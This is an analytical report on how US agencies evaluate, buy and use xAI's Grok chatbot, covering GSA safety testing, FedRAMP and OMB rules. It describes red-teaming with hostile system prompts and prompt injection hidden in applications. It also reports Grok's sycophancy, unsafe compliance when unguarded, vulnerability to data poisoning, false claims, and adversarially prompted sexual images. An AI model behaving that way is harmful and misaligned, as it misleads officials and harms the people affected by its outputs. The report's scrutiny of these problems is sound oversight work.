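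The argument for political control has two weaknesses. Purchasing rules exist partly to stop leaders from steering public business towards their friends, and an order that names one company without giving a reason is the kind they are meant to prevent. The argument also depends on voters being able to see who decided. Trump announced the ban on Anthropic publicly and a judge examined it within a month, but the public learned of the order to restore Grok only because Wired obtained an internal email.

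## What "approved" meant: safety tests and security checks

News reports on Grok use "approved" or "cleared" for five separate decisions, which different officials make for different reasons. The White House's order to restore Grok concerned only its place on the schedule, but Bloomberg Government soon reported in a headline that Grok was "cleared for use" across federal agencies. That wording suggests that somebody had examined Grok and found it safe for government work.

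| Decision | Who makes it | What it settles | Grok in September 2025 | Grok in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule listing | GSA's purchasing division | Price and contract terms | Listed | Listed |
| GSA safety clearance | GSA's AI safety team and data office | Whether a model behaves acceptably | Grok 4 usable within the team's guidelines | No announced change, though a GSA team has since reported safety problems |
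| Admission to USAi | GSA | Whether federal staff can use a model on GSA's own platform | Absent | No public sign of admission |
| FedRAMP authorisation | FedRAMP, here with a sponsoring agency | Whether a cloud service is secure enough | None | In process, at the High level |
| Authority to operate | Each agency | Whether that agency accepts the risk | None publicly known | None in FedRAMP's count |

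A schedule listing means that agencies can buy a product, but it is weak evidence of how the product behaves. GSA has encouraged people to treat a listing as more than an agreement on price and terms. When it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in August 2025, GSA (2025) called a listing "a trusted path into the federal marketplace" and invited "all approved AI providers" to seek one, without explaining who approves them. Josh Gruenbaum, the head of the purchasing division, added that GSA was focusing on models that put truthfulness and accuracy first. But GSA later removed Anthropic from the schedule because the president ordered it to, not because Claude had failed a test.

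### How GSA tests a model

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained the testing in an August 2025 interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA approves "families" of models, which have to pass a set of evaluations before a safety board judges whether the family meets its standards. Whitman described the testing as measurement and declined to speculate about whether GSA would use Grok.

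Much of the testing is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find how it fails. Whitman's team first runs a model without a system prompt to see how it behaves "in a neutral fashion", then with an ordinary system prompt, and then with a "negative" one, presumably meant to provoke bad behaviour. This approach suits Grok because xAI blamed faulty instructions for its antisemitic posts in July 2025. If a model behaves well without a prompt but badly with a hostile one, a buyer learns that its good behaviour depends on who writes the prompt.

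GSA runs the models inside its own systems, through the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Grok 3 had just become available on Microsoft's cloud, so the team could study it there. GSA was therefore examining the underlying model, separately from the public Grok account on X. The results may not carry over exactly to the subscription that Carahsoft sells, because xAI may add its own instructions and filters there.

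A GitHub project by a programmer affiliated with GSA gives some idea of the harms that testers look for. The project, which FedScoop found, is named ViolentUTF and includes a red-teaming guide that mentions toxicity and misinformation. GSA did not answer questions about the tool, so it is unclear whether anyone used it on Grok.

According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, a model goes through three evaluations before GSA offers it on the USAi platform. One tests safety (for example, whether the model produces hate speech), one tests how well it answers questions, and one is red-teaming. Safety teams specific to USAi review the results. A model could therefore meet GSA's requirements in another setting and still be waiting for admission to USAi.

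Agencies that use USAi can also see how GSA scores each model for bias. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said at a conference in September 2025 that the platform allows "head-to-head model comparisons". GSA bases the analysis on commercial tools and on controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* reports Shive's view that users must check models for themselves and should not "blindly trust" what companies sell. Grok was not on USAi, so agencies considering it could not compare it with other models there.

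GSA also has rules for its own use of AI. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), published five days after the Grok announcement, describes a governance board that sets the agency's risk tolerance and an oversight committee that reviews every request to use AI. The safety board Whitman had mentioned in August may be one of these bodies or a separate group. Before deploying AI for a high-impact use, GSA staff must submit an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and results from real-world tests. These rules would not bind another agency, such as the Treasury, if it ordered Grok from the schedule.

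In the same plan, Whitman wrote that GSA was preparing evaluations with NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend federal networks. The evaluations would compare leading models for robustness, bias and resistance to attack. This would give buyers test results from outside both GSA and the supplier.

### What GSA said about Grok 3 and Grok 4

GSA's account of its findings comes from an unnamed official who spoke to FedScoop when the agreement was announced. The AI safety team had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from data scientists in the office of the chief data officer. It tried to reproduce the July faults, looked for systemic biases and sought the root cause. The team gave its results to the chief data officer's office, which decided that Grok 4 was usable within the team's guidelines. The official added that GSA was "continuously monitoring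 and conducting safety benchmarks".

This is a conditional clearance of one model, and the official did not specify the conditions. The guidelines might require a particular system prompt, a filter on Grok's answers or a ban on certain tasks. An agency would have to configure Grok very differently in each case.

The official also did not say whether the testers managed to reproduce the faults, which a buyer would want to know. If they did, GSA would know that the wrong instructions could bring the behaviour back. If they did not, the cause might have been specific to the account on X, or the testers might not have found the instructions that trigger the behaviour.

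The official also didn't mention Grok 3, which was already for sale on GSA Advantage, or Grok 4 Fast, which is part of the 42-cent agreement. GSA may have counted Grok 4 Fast as part of the model family it had tested.

The safety board's role is also unclear. In August, Whitman expected to take the results to the board. In September, the official attributed the decision to the chief data officer's office, which Whitman also ran. He may well have consulted the board, but its verdict is not in the public account.

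GSA has suggested prompts to government users that may indicate what the guidelines are like. According to a summary of Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, they instruct a chatbot to "remain neutral, factual, and nonpartisan at all times", never knowingly deceive users, and avoid controversial subjects. These instructions are nearly the opposite of those xAI blamed for the July posts. If the clearance of Grok 4 assumed a prompt like this, it would offer little assurance to an agency that didn't use one.

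### Why Grok stayed off USAi

xAI was one of six additional companies whose models GSA considered including in USAi at launch, according to early demonstrations described in Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025). After the 42-cent agreement made Grok available to every federal agency, Fast Company reported that USAi still did not include it because GSA had not finished its internal safety testing.

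Five months after the agreement, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) gave the most detailed account of their doubts. A GSA team that studies AI had written a report on Grok's safety problems and circulated it to the agency's top officials. The team found that the failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to unusual cases. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that safety concerns were the main reason Grok was absent from USAi.

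*Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, Wilkins's summary of the Journal's story, reports that the concerns reached Edward Forst, GSA's administrator. GSA considered Grok too sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with its user, and too easy to manipulate. An official who asks a sycophantic model whether a grant application looks fraudulent is more likely to be told that it does. A model that is easy to manipulate might follow instructions that an applicant has hidden in the application.

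In the weeks before the Journal's story, GSA officials were nevertheless told to put xAI's logo on USAi. They did, but the site still offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta. It is unclear from the Journal's account who gave the instruction. In late November 2026, USAi advertised models from "Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, and more". "More" could include xAI, but GSA has not publicly announced that it has added Grok.

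Officials elsewhere had reached similar conclusions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, carried out a classified review of language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok. Its reasons included weak guardrails, training data that was hard to trace and too little red-teaming by xAI. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, oversaw a team that circulated memos about Grok's safety. He resigned in February 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to people who spoke to the Journal.

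People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the newspaper that it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot* says the officials gave their warnings before the Pentagon decided that February to allow Grok in classified settings.

Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people, and some of it is old. The NSA completed its review before xAI released either of the models that GSA tested. But the complaints come from several agencies with no obvious reason to coordinate, and more than one complaint is about weak guardrails. That makes the GSA team's finding more credible than it would be alone.

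### Do GSA's two findings conflict?

The official's statement and the later report can both be accurate. In September 2025 GSA judged Grok 4 usable within guidelines. The report described Grok in "unguarded configurations", which presumably means without a protective system prompt or filters. A model can behave acceptably with these protections and badly without them, and Whitman's team tested for that difference. GSA may have known about the weakness in September and written its guidelines to contain it. The findings may also concern different versions of Grok, because xAI kept releasing models in between.

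GSA's response to the safety team's findings is harder to defend. It kept Grok off USAi, where it could have put its own prompt and filters around the model for every user, but let agencies buy it from Carahsoft. When they do, GSA does not control the configuration, and the published terms do not require the buyer to follow the safety team's guidelines.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. GSA operates USAi and is responsible for what happens there, so it can be expected to apply a strict standard. An agency that buys from the schedule has its own security officials and may want Grok for a purpose where its faults matter less. For example, the Journal's sources said officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, where its readiness to play along may be useful, though it is a weakness when giving advice.

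Gruenbaum's reply to the newspaper is consistent with this reasoning. He said GSA had followed its procedures and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule". He was defending the sale of Grok and, in the quoted statement, did not address its absence from USAi.

But leaving the decision to agencies works only if they know what GSA found. GSA has not published its scores for Grok, the safety team's guidelines or the later report. The public has only one official's summary, one quoted phrase and descriptions from anonymous sources. In a letter of 15 March 2026, Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to summarise the concerns in the GSA and NSA analyses and explain what his department had done about each. An agency considering Grok has a better chance of getting the GSA report than Warren, a senator in the minority party, and should ask for it before ordering.

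### Newer models

GSA cleared Grok 4 in 2025, and xAI has probably since moved the agencies that subscribed at the 42-cent price to newer models. Those models were trained differently and may behave differently, so the clearance is weak evidence of how they behave. The continuous monitoring that the official promised would address this, as long as GSA tests each new model and tells agencies the result.

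The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in November 2026 that safeguards failed on all four chatbots it tested: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

### FedRAMP and the Pentagon's security levels

FedRAMP covers a different risk, that a cloud service will fail to keep its customers' data secure. Grok had no FedRAMP authorisation in September 2025, and GSA described only the paid upgrades as "aligned" with FedRAMP. A company can call its product aligned if it has built it to match the requirements, but authorisation requires assessors and officials to agree that the product meets them.

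A few weeks earlier, on 18 August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) had opened a faster route by giving priority to AI chat services for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a company must show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It must also guarantee that customers' data stays separate, be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP's streamlined "20x" process within two months, and have its service on the schedule. Grok had lost its place on the schedule by mid-August and regained it at the end of the month. The only service on FedRAMP's published priority list is OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise.

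xAI has taken a slower route to a higher level. In April 2026, FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reported that the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring its bid for FedRAMP High, the level for the government's most sensitive unclassified work. xAI must satisfy more than 400 security controls and undergo an assessment by an outside firm. The accounting firm Schellman estimates that the process can take a couple of years. At that pace, xAI would finish in 2028, well after the 42-cent offer expires.

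Little seems to have changed since then. In May 2026, FedRAMP listed Grok for Government with no authorisations. In late November, FedRAMP had an entry that matches xAI's bid in date and level. As of 10 April, that entry's status was "Agency Auth In Process" and it still had no authorisations.

Most of Grok's main competitors are further along in FedRAMP certification, though at levels below High. FedRAMP now sorts services into classes from A, the entry level, to D, which corresponds to High. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity was the first company to earn a full Class C certification, roughly the old "moderate" level, under the streamlined process. ChatGPT has a pilot certification in the same class, and Google's Gemini for Government has one in Class B. Anthropic had only begun the process for its own product, which,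 like Grok, had no certificate.

GSA requires only that an application be in progress, so Grok has met the requirement since at least 10 April 2026. It is less clear that Grok met it during the first six months of the offer, although xAI may have started preparing before FedRAMP recorded its status.

Even if the bid succeeds, the authorisation might not cover the 42-cent product. FedScoop calls the product under review "Grok Enterprise for Government", and GSA describes the FedRAMP-aligned versions as upgrades. An agency should therefore check that the authorisation applies to the subscription it has bought.

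FedRAMP authorisation would also not settle the argument about Grok's behaviour. FedRAMP's controls concern the security of a service, and a chatbot can store data securely and still give biased answers. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that authorising Grok would "undermine public trust" in the government's adoption of AI, because Grok's answers have a clear political slant. Her objection is better directed at the agencies that choose Grok and at the White House rules on ideological bias.

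The Pentagon makes its own security decisions. Its Impact Levels run from 2, for public or non-critical information, to 6, for information classified up to secret. GSA did not say in its announcement which level the upgraded Grok was aligned with. In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to allow Grok in classified settings. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google and OpenAI had approval only for unclassified settings at the time. Warren asked in her letter what testing the department had done before that decision to allow Grok. The Pentagon's acceptance of the risk does not commit any civilian agency to accept it.

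### The agency's own decision

An authority to operate is the most important decision in practice, because it applies to one system at one agency. Shive said every agency has "an obligation and responsibility" to decide for itself what risk is acceptable. GSA can supply evidence, but its safety clearance does not replace the agency's own decision.

This step is harder with Grok because it isn't on USAi, so agencies have to do more of the authorisation work themselves. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued in October 2026 that the platform spares agencies lengthy authorisation processes because GSA has already done the "boring work", Bracken reported. Under USAi, one agreement is also supposed to replace separate security reviews for each supplier.

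GSA's advice to build on another agency's authority is hard to follow for Grok. FedRAMP counts the letters in which agencies grant this authority, and Grok had none in May 2026. ChatGPT, Gemini for Government and Perplexity had one each. The document-storage company Box had 51, so an agency that wanted to use Box could consult many earlier reviews.

Several agencies nevertheless use Grok. They may have authorised it without sending FedRAMP a letter, limited it to trials with harmless data, or reached it through a cloud service they had already authorised. FedRAMP's figures are also incomplete. According to Will, FedRAMP has admitted that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the services in its 20x pilot. An agency may therefore have reviewed Grok despite the count of zero, but a newcomer cannot find such a review through FedRAMP's public list.

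### Leaked conversations and the promises to government users

On 21 August 2025 it emerged that more than 370,000 conversations with Grok were open to public search, according to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*. Some contained instructions for assassination. Warren later cited the exposure, which the BBC had reported, as a leak of "supposedly private information" and asked what would stop Grok from leaking military secrets. GSA put Grok back on the schedule within about ten days of the news.

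The conversations came from xAI's consumer chatbot, and there is no public evidence that conversations from a government subscription have leaked in the same way. But the incident is relevant to federal buyers because it showed that xAI had not kept users' conversations out of search engines. The content also fits the later finding by GSA's team that Grok complied too readily with unsafe requests.

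xAI's promises to government customers are stronger than a consumer would get, though mostly general. Besides the commercial security audit and access controls that Carahsoft advertises, they include xAI's policy against training models on customers' data. Carahsoft's offer page does not claim a FedRAMP authorisation.

The contract may require more of xAI. The service agreement that FedScoop found on Carahsoft's website in 2025 includes a data processing addendum. These addenda normally set out how a supplier may store, use and delete a customer's data, but FedScoop did not report what this one requires.

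Google can list only pages that have a public web address, so an agency should ask whether conversations in its subscription can get one and whether an administrator can prevent that. FedRAMP requires the AI services it prioritizes to guarantee that nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission, and the agency should ask for the same guarantee.

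## Whether federal rules allow Grok to be used

No federal rule bans Grok by name or clears it for general use. The White House and GSA have set conditions for buying and using AI, which an agency must meet in addition to its security checks. The conditions that apply to Grok depend on when an agency ordered it and what its staff use it for. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has written to OMB three times arguing that Grok cannot meet these conditions.

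### The rule on using AI

OMB's main rule on agencies' use of AI is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo of 3 April 2025 by OMB director Russell Vought. It covers "new and existing" AI at nearly all executive agencies, so it applies to Grok as soon as an agency starts using it, regardless of the date of the GSA agreement. The memo does not cover national security systems.

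The strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. Vought's memo defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as someone's civil rights, health, safety or access to government programmes. The label depends on how the AI is used, so Grok has no fixed status under the memo, and an agency can have both high-impact and ordinary uses of the same subscription.

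For a high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deploying it, write an impact assessment and keep monitoring the results. It must also train the system's operators, have people oversee it, take feedback, and give those affected a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use for which it does not follow them.

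There are two exceptions. An agency can run a pilot of limited scale and duration if its chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

### The rule on buying AI

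The same day, Vought issued a companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to test products as far as practicable before buying them, using data that the vendor cannot see. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system and must permanently bar the vendor from training its public or commercial AI on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent.

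M-25-22 covers contracts that agencies award under solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo. GSA announced the Grok agreement on 25 September, five days before the cut-off. GSA had little to gain from the timing, because it added Grok to a schedule contract that Carahsoft already held, and the memo will not apply to that contract until GSA extends it. The current term runs to August 2028.

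An agency's own purchase is harder to classify. If it asks Carahsoft for a quote today, it has arguably issued a new solicitation, long after the cut-off. Vought did not mention orders from existing contracts when he set the memo's scope, so the question is unsettled. A cautious agency would follow M-25-22 anyway. Either way, the agency needs an authority to operate, because older security law requires one and Vought only restated that requirement.

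### The executive order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agency heads may procure only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
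- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The executive order was in force when GSA signed its agreement with xAI, but agencies had no method for applying it because OMB had not yet issued the guidance that Trump told agency heads to take into account. He required the new contract terms only in contracts signed after that guidance was issued. The guidance was due by 20 November 2025, but Vought issued it on 11 December, as M-26-04.

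That memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires terms on the two principles in every new "solicitation or order" for a language model. An agency inviting offers must ask the vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report answers that breach the principles. It can ask for more, such as system prompts or bias test results. It should also make the terms material to payment, so that it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

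Vought asked agencies to add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and in any case before extending them. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) calls this "a massive loophole" and cites Grok's 18-month deal as an example. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, belongs to the coalition that has asked OMB to stop the use of Grok.

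Hickok is right about agencies that ordered Grok before 11 December 2025, but her criticism is much weaker for later buyers. Each agency's order is a separate purchase, and Vought's wording covers orders. An agency that ordered Grok in January 2026 should therefore have included the new terms in its order, even though GSA had negotiated the offer four months earlier.

Agencies may need some effort to get the documents. Vought acknowledged that when an agency buys from a reseller, the information it can get depends on the developer's willingness to help. Hickok reports that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. xAI later published a model card in which it acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it was doing about them. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". But Vought set no minimum level of detail, so even a card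 with little information may satisfy the rule.

The executive order also requires new contracts to make the vendor pay for removing a model if an agency ends the contract over a breach that the vendor has not fixed. That cost could easily be the largest sum involved in a 42-cent order.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA released a first draft of its own contract clause for AI on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it to all new and existing schedule contracts in its next bulk update, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The clause would then have applied to Carahsoft's contract, including Grok. MeriTalk reported that the draft would have let the government suspend a failing AI tool until the vendor fixed it. Within three weeks, GSA had moved the clause to a later update and given companies more time to comment (GovWin's *GSA Delays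 Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

A revised draft in June drew more than 75 comments. Industry mainly complained that GSA had put responsibility on the wrong companies, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its own platform, objected to answering for systems it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to make one for the whole government. Nvidia was concerned that the clause would shut out open models, which anyone can download, because their publishers might have no dealings with the government and no means of meeting the obligations. A contractors' coalition added that its members could not guarantee the neutrality of models they did not own, which is much the same position Carahsoft is in with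 Grok.

GSA issued the clause around 1 October 2026 as a "deviation", which lets it change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking ends. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October and includes changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). GSA removed the list of "unbiased AI principles", and contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, and the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

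In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah". She thought the changes reflected how unworkable the principles were, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use the phrase "ideological content" to reject whatever they disliked. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had made the clause more workable for commercial sellers.

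The clause probably does not cover the Grok offer, because it applies to new contracts and Carahsoft's schedule contract is older. GSA could still amend that contract, as it meant to do in the spring. Until it does, a buyer who wants the clause's protections for government data would have to negotiate for them.

### One model, two tasks

Suppose a benefits agency ordered Grok in January 2026. A manager uses it to draft an email to staff about new office hours. A claims office uses it to rank 10,000 disability claims by how likely each applicant is to qualify, so that caseworkers can start with the strongest.

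| Duty | Drafting the email | Ranking the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate | Yes | Yes |
| Contract terms on truth-seeking and neutrality | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy rules | Only if the email contains personal information | Yes, since claims contain medical and financial details |
| Testing before deployment | No specific duty | Yes |
| Impact assessment with an independent reviewer | No | Yes |
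| Human review and appeal for those affected | No | Yes, where appropriate |
| Duty to stop if the agency does not follow the minimum practices | No | Yes |

The email is the easy case because nobody's rights depend on it and the manager can read it before sending it. If Grok added a false or offensive sentence, the manager could report it, but M-25-21 would not require the agency to stop using Grok.

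The ranking is harder to classify. Vought presumed that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding applications for critical federal benefits. He also wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the agency could not settle the matter by replying that Grok only sets the order in which caseworkers read the files and that a person decides every claim. The answer depends on how much the ranking affects applicants. If caseworkers read every file within a week, a low rank makes almost no difference to an applicant. If applicants at the bottom wait eight months, or tired caseworkers reject them after a glance, Grok's output has largely decided who gets the benefit and when.

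An official who still thought the use was not high-impact would have to explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency would have to publish a summary. If the use was high-impact, the agency would have to follow all the minimum practices. The agency cannot inspect Grok's code, but Vought allows an agency in that position to query a model and study its answers. It could have Grok rank old claims and compare the rankings with caseworkers' decisions, then change only the applicants' names and see whether the rankings changed. It would also have to reassess the system after a significant change to the model, so tests on Grok 4 would not automatically carry over to Grok 4.3.

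### The argument for suspending Grok

J.B. Branch, who works on technology accountability at Public Citizen, has made the fullest case against federal use of Grok. *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (Branch, 2025) explained a letter of 29 October 2025 in which Public Citizen and other groups asked OMB to suspend and withdraw Grok. Branch also wanted OMB to publish any safety tests behind GSA's decision and to say whether anyone had checked Grok against the executive order. The third letter, signed by more than 30 organisations in early 2026, urged OMB to bar Grok from all federal systems, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. Branch developed the legal argument in a longer essay that winter, *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* (Branch).

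His argument has three premises:

1. Federal rules require AI systems to be truthful, neutral and subject to risk management, and require agencies to stop using systems that are not.
2. Grok's record shows that it does not meet these standards.
3. OMB and GSA have the power to suspend Grok, and the rules oblige them to use it until they have completed a full review.

### Do the rules set that standard?

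Branch overstates what the rules require. He wrote that the two April memos oblige agencies to discontinue any AI system that fails the executive order's standards or poses risks they cannot reduce. The memos were issued more than three months before the executive order, so they cannot have incorporated its standards. The duty to discontinue under M-25-21 applies to high-impact uses. In M-25-22, Vought only advised agencies to decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them retire a system. The claims office in the example might therefore have to stop using Grok while the manager kept using it.

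It is also unclear whether the neutrality principle covers unintended bias. Trump's order bars developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgements, and the AI Action Plan, which Lee and colleagues quote, refers to "top-down ideological bias". Both phrases suggest that the target is bias somebody builds in. If so, a model that unintentionally absorbed a prejudice from its training data would not breach that part of the principle. A vendor can also comply by disclosing its ideological instructions, for example in a published system prompt. An agency could defend a stricter reading because the order also says that models themselves must be neutral, but the references to intent and disclosure make that reading less natural.

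To show a breach under the narrower reading, critics would need evidence that xAI put the slant into Grok. They have some, because xAI wrote the instructions that it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. But it is debatable whether telling a model not to fear offending the "politically correct" encodes a partisan judgement, and xAI withdrew those instructions.

Critics have a better case under the truth-seeking principle, which does not depend on the developer's intent. Hickok cites Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came close to conceding the critics' point in Senate testimony. Branch recounts that, when asked about Grok's antisemitic answers, he agreed that they "obviously aren't true-seeking and accurate" and were "the type of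 behavior" the executive order was meant to avoid.

But truth-seeking cannot mean that a model is never wrong, because agencies could not then buy any language model. Trump told OMB to allow for technical limitations, and Vought turned the principle into duties to obtain documents, collect complaints and correct breaches. Grok's false answers are a good reason for an agency to demand more evidence from xAI, but no rule sets a number of false answers that would disqualify it.

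Branch replies to this kind of objection that flaws in other models do not excuse Grok's. That is a good answer for conduct that no system should ever engage in, but it is less convincing when the standard is a matter of degree. An agency applying such a standard has to ask how much worse Grok is than the alternatives, and GSA has not published the scores that would help it answer.

### Does the public chatbot's record count?

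The most serious recent evidence against Grok comes from early 2026, when it produced sexualised images of women and children at scale without their consent. Authorities in the European Union, India and Malaysia opened inquiries, and British regulators opened urgent ones. The attorneys general of California and Arizona also began investigations, and California's, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist demand.

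Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts can produce unexpected results, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. xAI and X announced new safeguards, but Branch reports that independent tests still found gaps, particularly on Grok's own website and app. He also notes that in February 2025 Musk had invited users to post their "best unhinged" sexual content from Grok, which makes the misuse look foreseeable.

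All of this happened on products for the general public. An agency's subscription may have different instructions and filters, and it can work with images but may not be able to generate them. The incident therefore does not prove that a federal employee could have made the same pictures at work.

The behavior of Grok's consumer version is some evidence about xAI, because a company's government and consumer products share underlying models, and probably many of the same engineers and testing habits. Branch argues that a system whose safeguards users can predictably get around is not under control, whichever version is involved. That is consistent with the GSA team's finding that Grok tends to comply with unsafe requests when it lacks protective settings. GSA's approach to its own platform, USAi, is not reassuring, since Hickok quotes the agency as saying that the platform has no guardrails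 "beyond those provided by our model providers".

Sexualised images are a grave harm, but they have little bearing on the two principles in the executive order because they are neither false answers to factual questions nor partisan judgements. Vought also asked agencies to apply M-26-04 to image tools only "where practicable". The incident matters most for risk management, where an agency must decide whether it trusts xAI to prevent foreseeable misuse. An agency should give it a lot of weight when planning a high-impact or public-facing use of Grok, but it matters much less for the internal email.

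### Who would have to suspend it?

Branch is right that the government can suspend Grok without a new law. GSA can remove a product from the schedule, as it did with Anthropic's. If the government based a suspension of Grok on safety evidence and gave xAI notice and a chance to respond, the suspension would be much easier to defend legally than that removal was.

It is harder to show that anyone must suspend Grok across the whole government. Trump's executive order addresses agency heads, and Vought's memos put the duties on each agency and its chief AI officer. GSA must judge its own use of Grok like any other agency, and because it holds the contract with Carahsoft, it should add the terms on truth-seeking and neutrality if practicable. Neither responsibility requires it to make Grok unavailable to other agencies. OMB writes the guidance and can ask agencies to account for their high-impact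 uses, but nothing in these documents requires it to suspend a particular product.

Kratsios, a White House official, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had still not penalized xAI and was instead expanding its use of Grok. GSA has said it will keep Grok on the schedule.

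Public Citizen cannot easily enforce the executive order or M-25-21 in court, because by their own terms neither gives the public rights it can enforce against the government. Enforcement therefore depends on the agencies themselves and on OMB, which is part of the same White House that ordered Grok back onto the schedule. An agency head who concludes that Grok is unsuitable can end the agency's use of it, or decline to order it, without waiting for OMB or GSA.

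## How far federal agencies use Grok

Public evidence of civilian agencies using Grok is limited to a few pilots, some routine office work and a role in one government website. The Pentagon went further in August 2026, when it opened Grok to its workforce of more than 3 million, apparently under a separate agreement.

Announcements about Grok tend to blur four levels of adoption:

1. Available to order: an agency may buy Grok at an agreed price.
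2. Ordered: the agency has placed an order or signed a contract.
3. Open to staff: at least some employees can log in, if only for a trial.
4. Used in regular work: employees rely on Grok for actual tasks.

| Organisation | Date of evidence | Level the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | May 2026 | Available to order, with no confirmed use |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | April 2026 | Available to order; xAI lost a bid for a separate product |
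| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 2025 inventory | Open to some staff, as a pilot |
| Election Assistance Commission | 2025 inventory and May 2026 | Open to some staff, as a pilot |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 2025 inventory | Used in work, how often unknown |
| Office of Personnel Management | 2025 inventory | Used in work, how often unknown |
| Pentagon, classified networks | May 2026 | Ordered and reportedly deployed |
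| Pentagon, GenAI.mil platform | 31 August 2026 | Open to staff |
| America.gov, run by GSA | 29 September 2026 | In service, but for the public |

### What the AI inventories record

Civilian agencies list their uses of AI in inventories, which OMB combines. The best count of Grok's entries comes from the Reuters article *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (21 May 2026). In the 2025 inventory, Reuters found more than 400 uses that named a specific vendor. Three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for OpenAI's models, 33 for Gemini and other Google products, and 26 for Anthropic's Claude.

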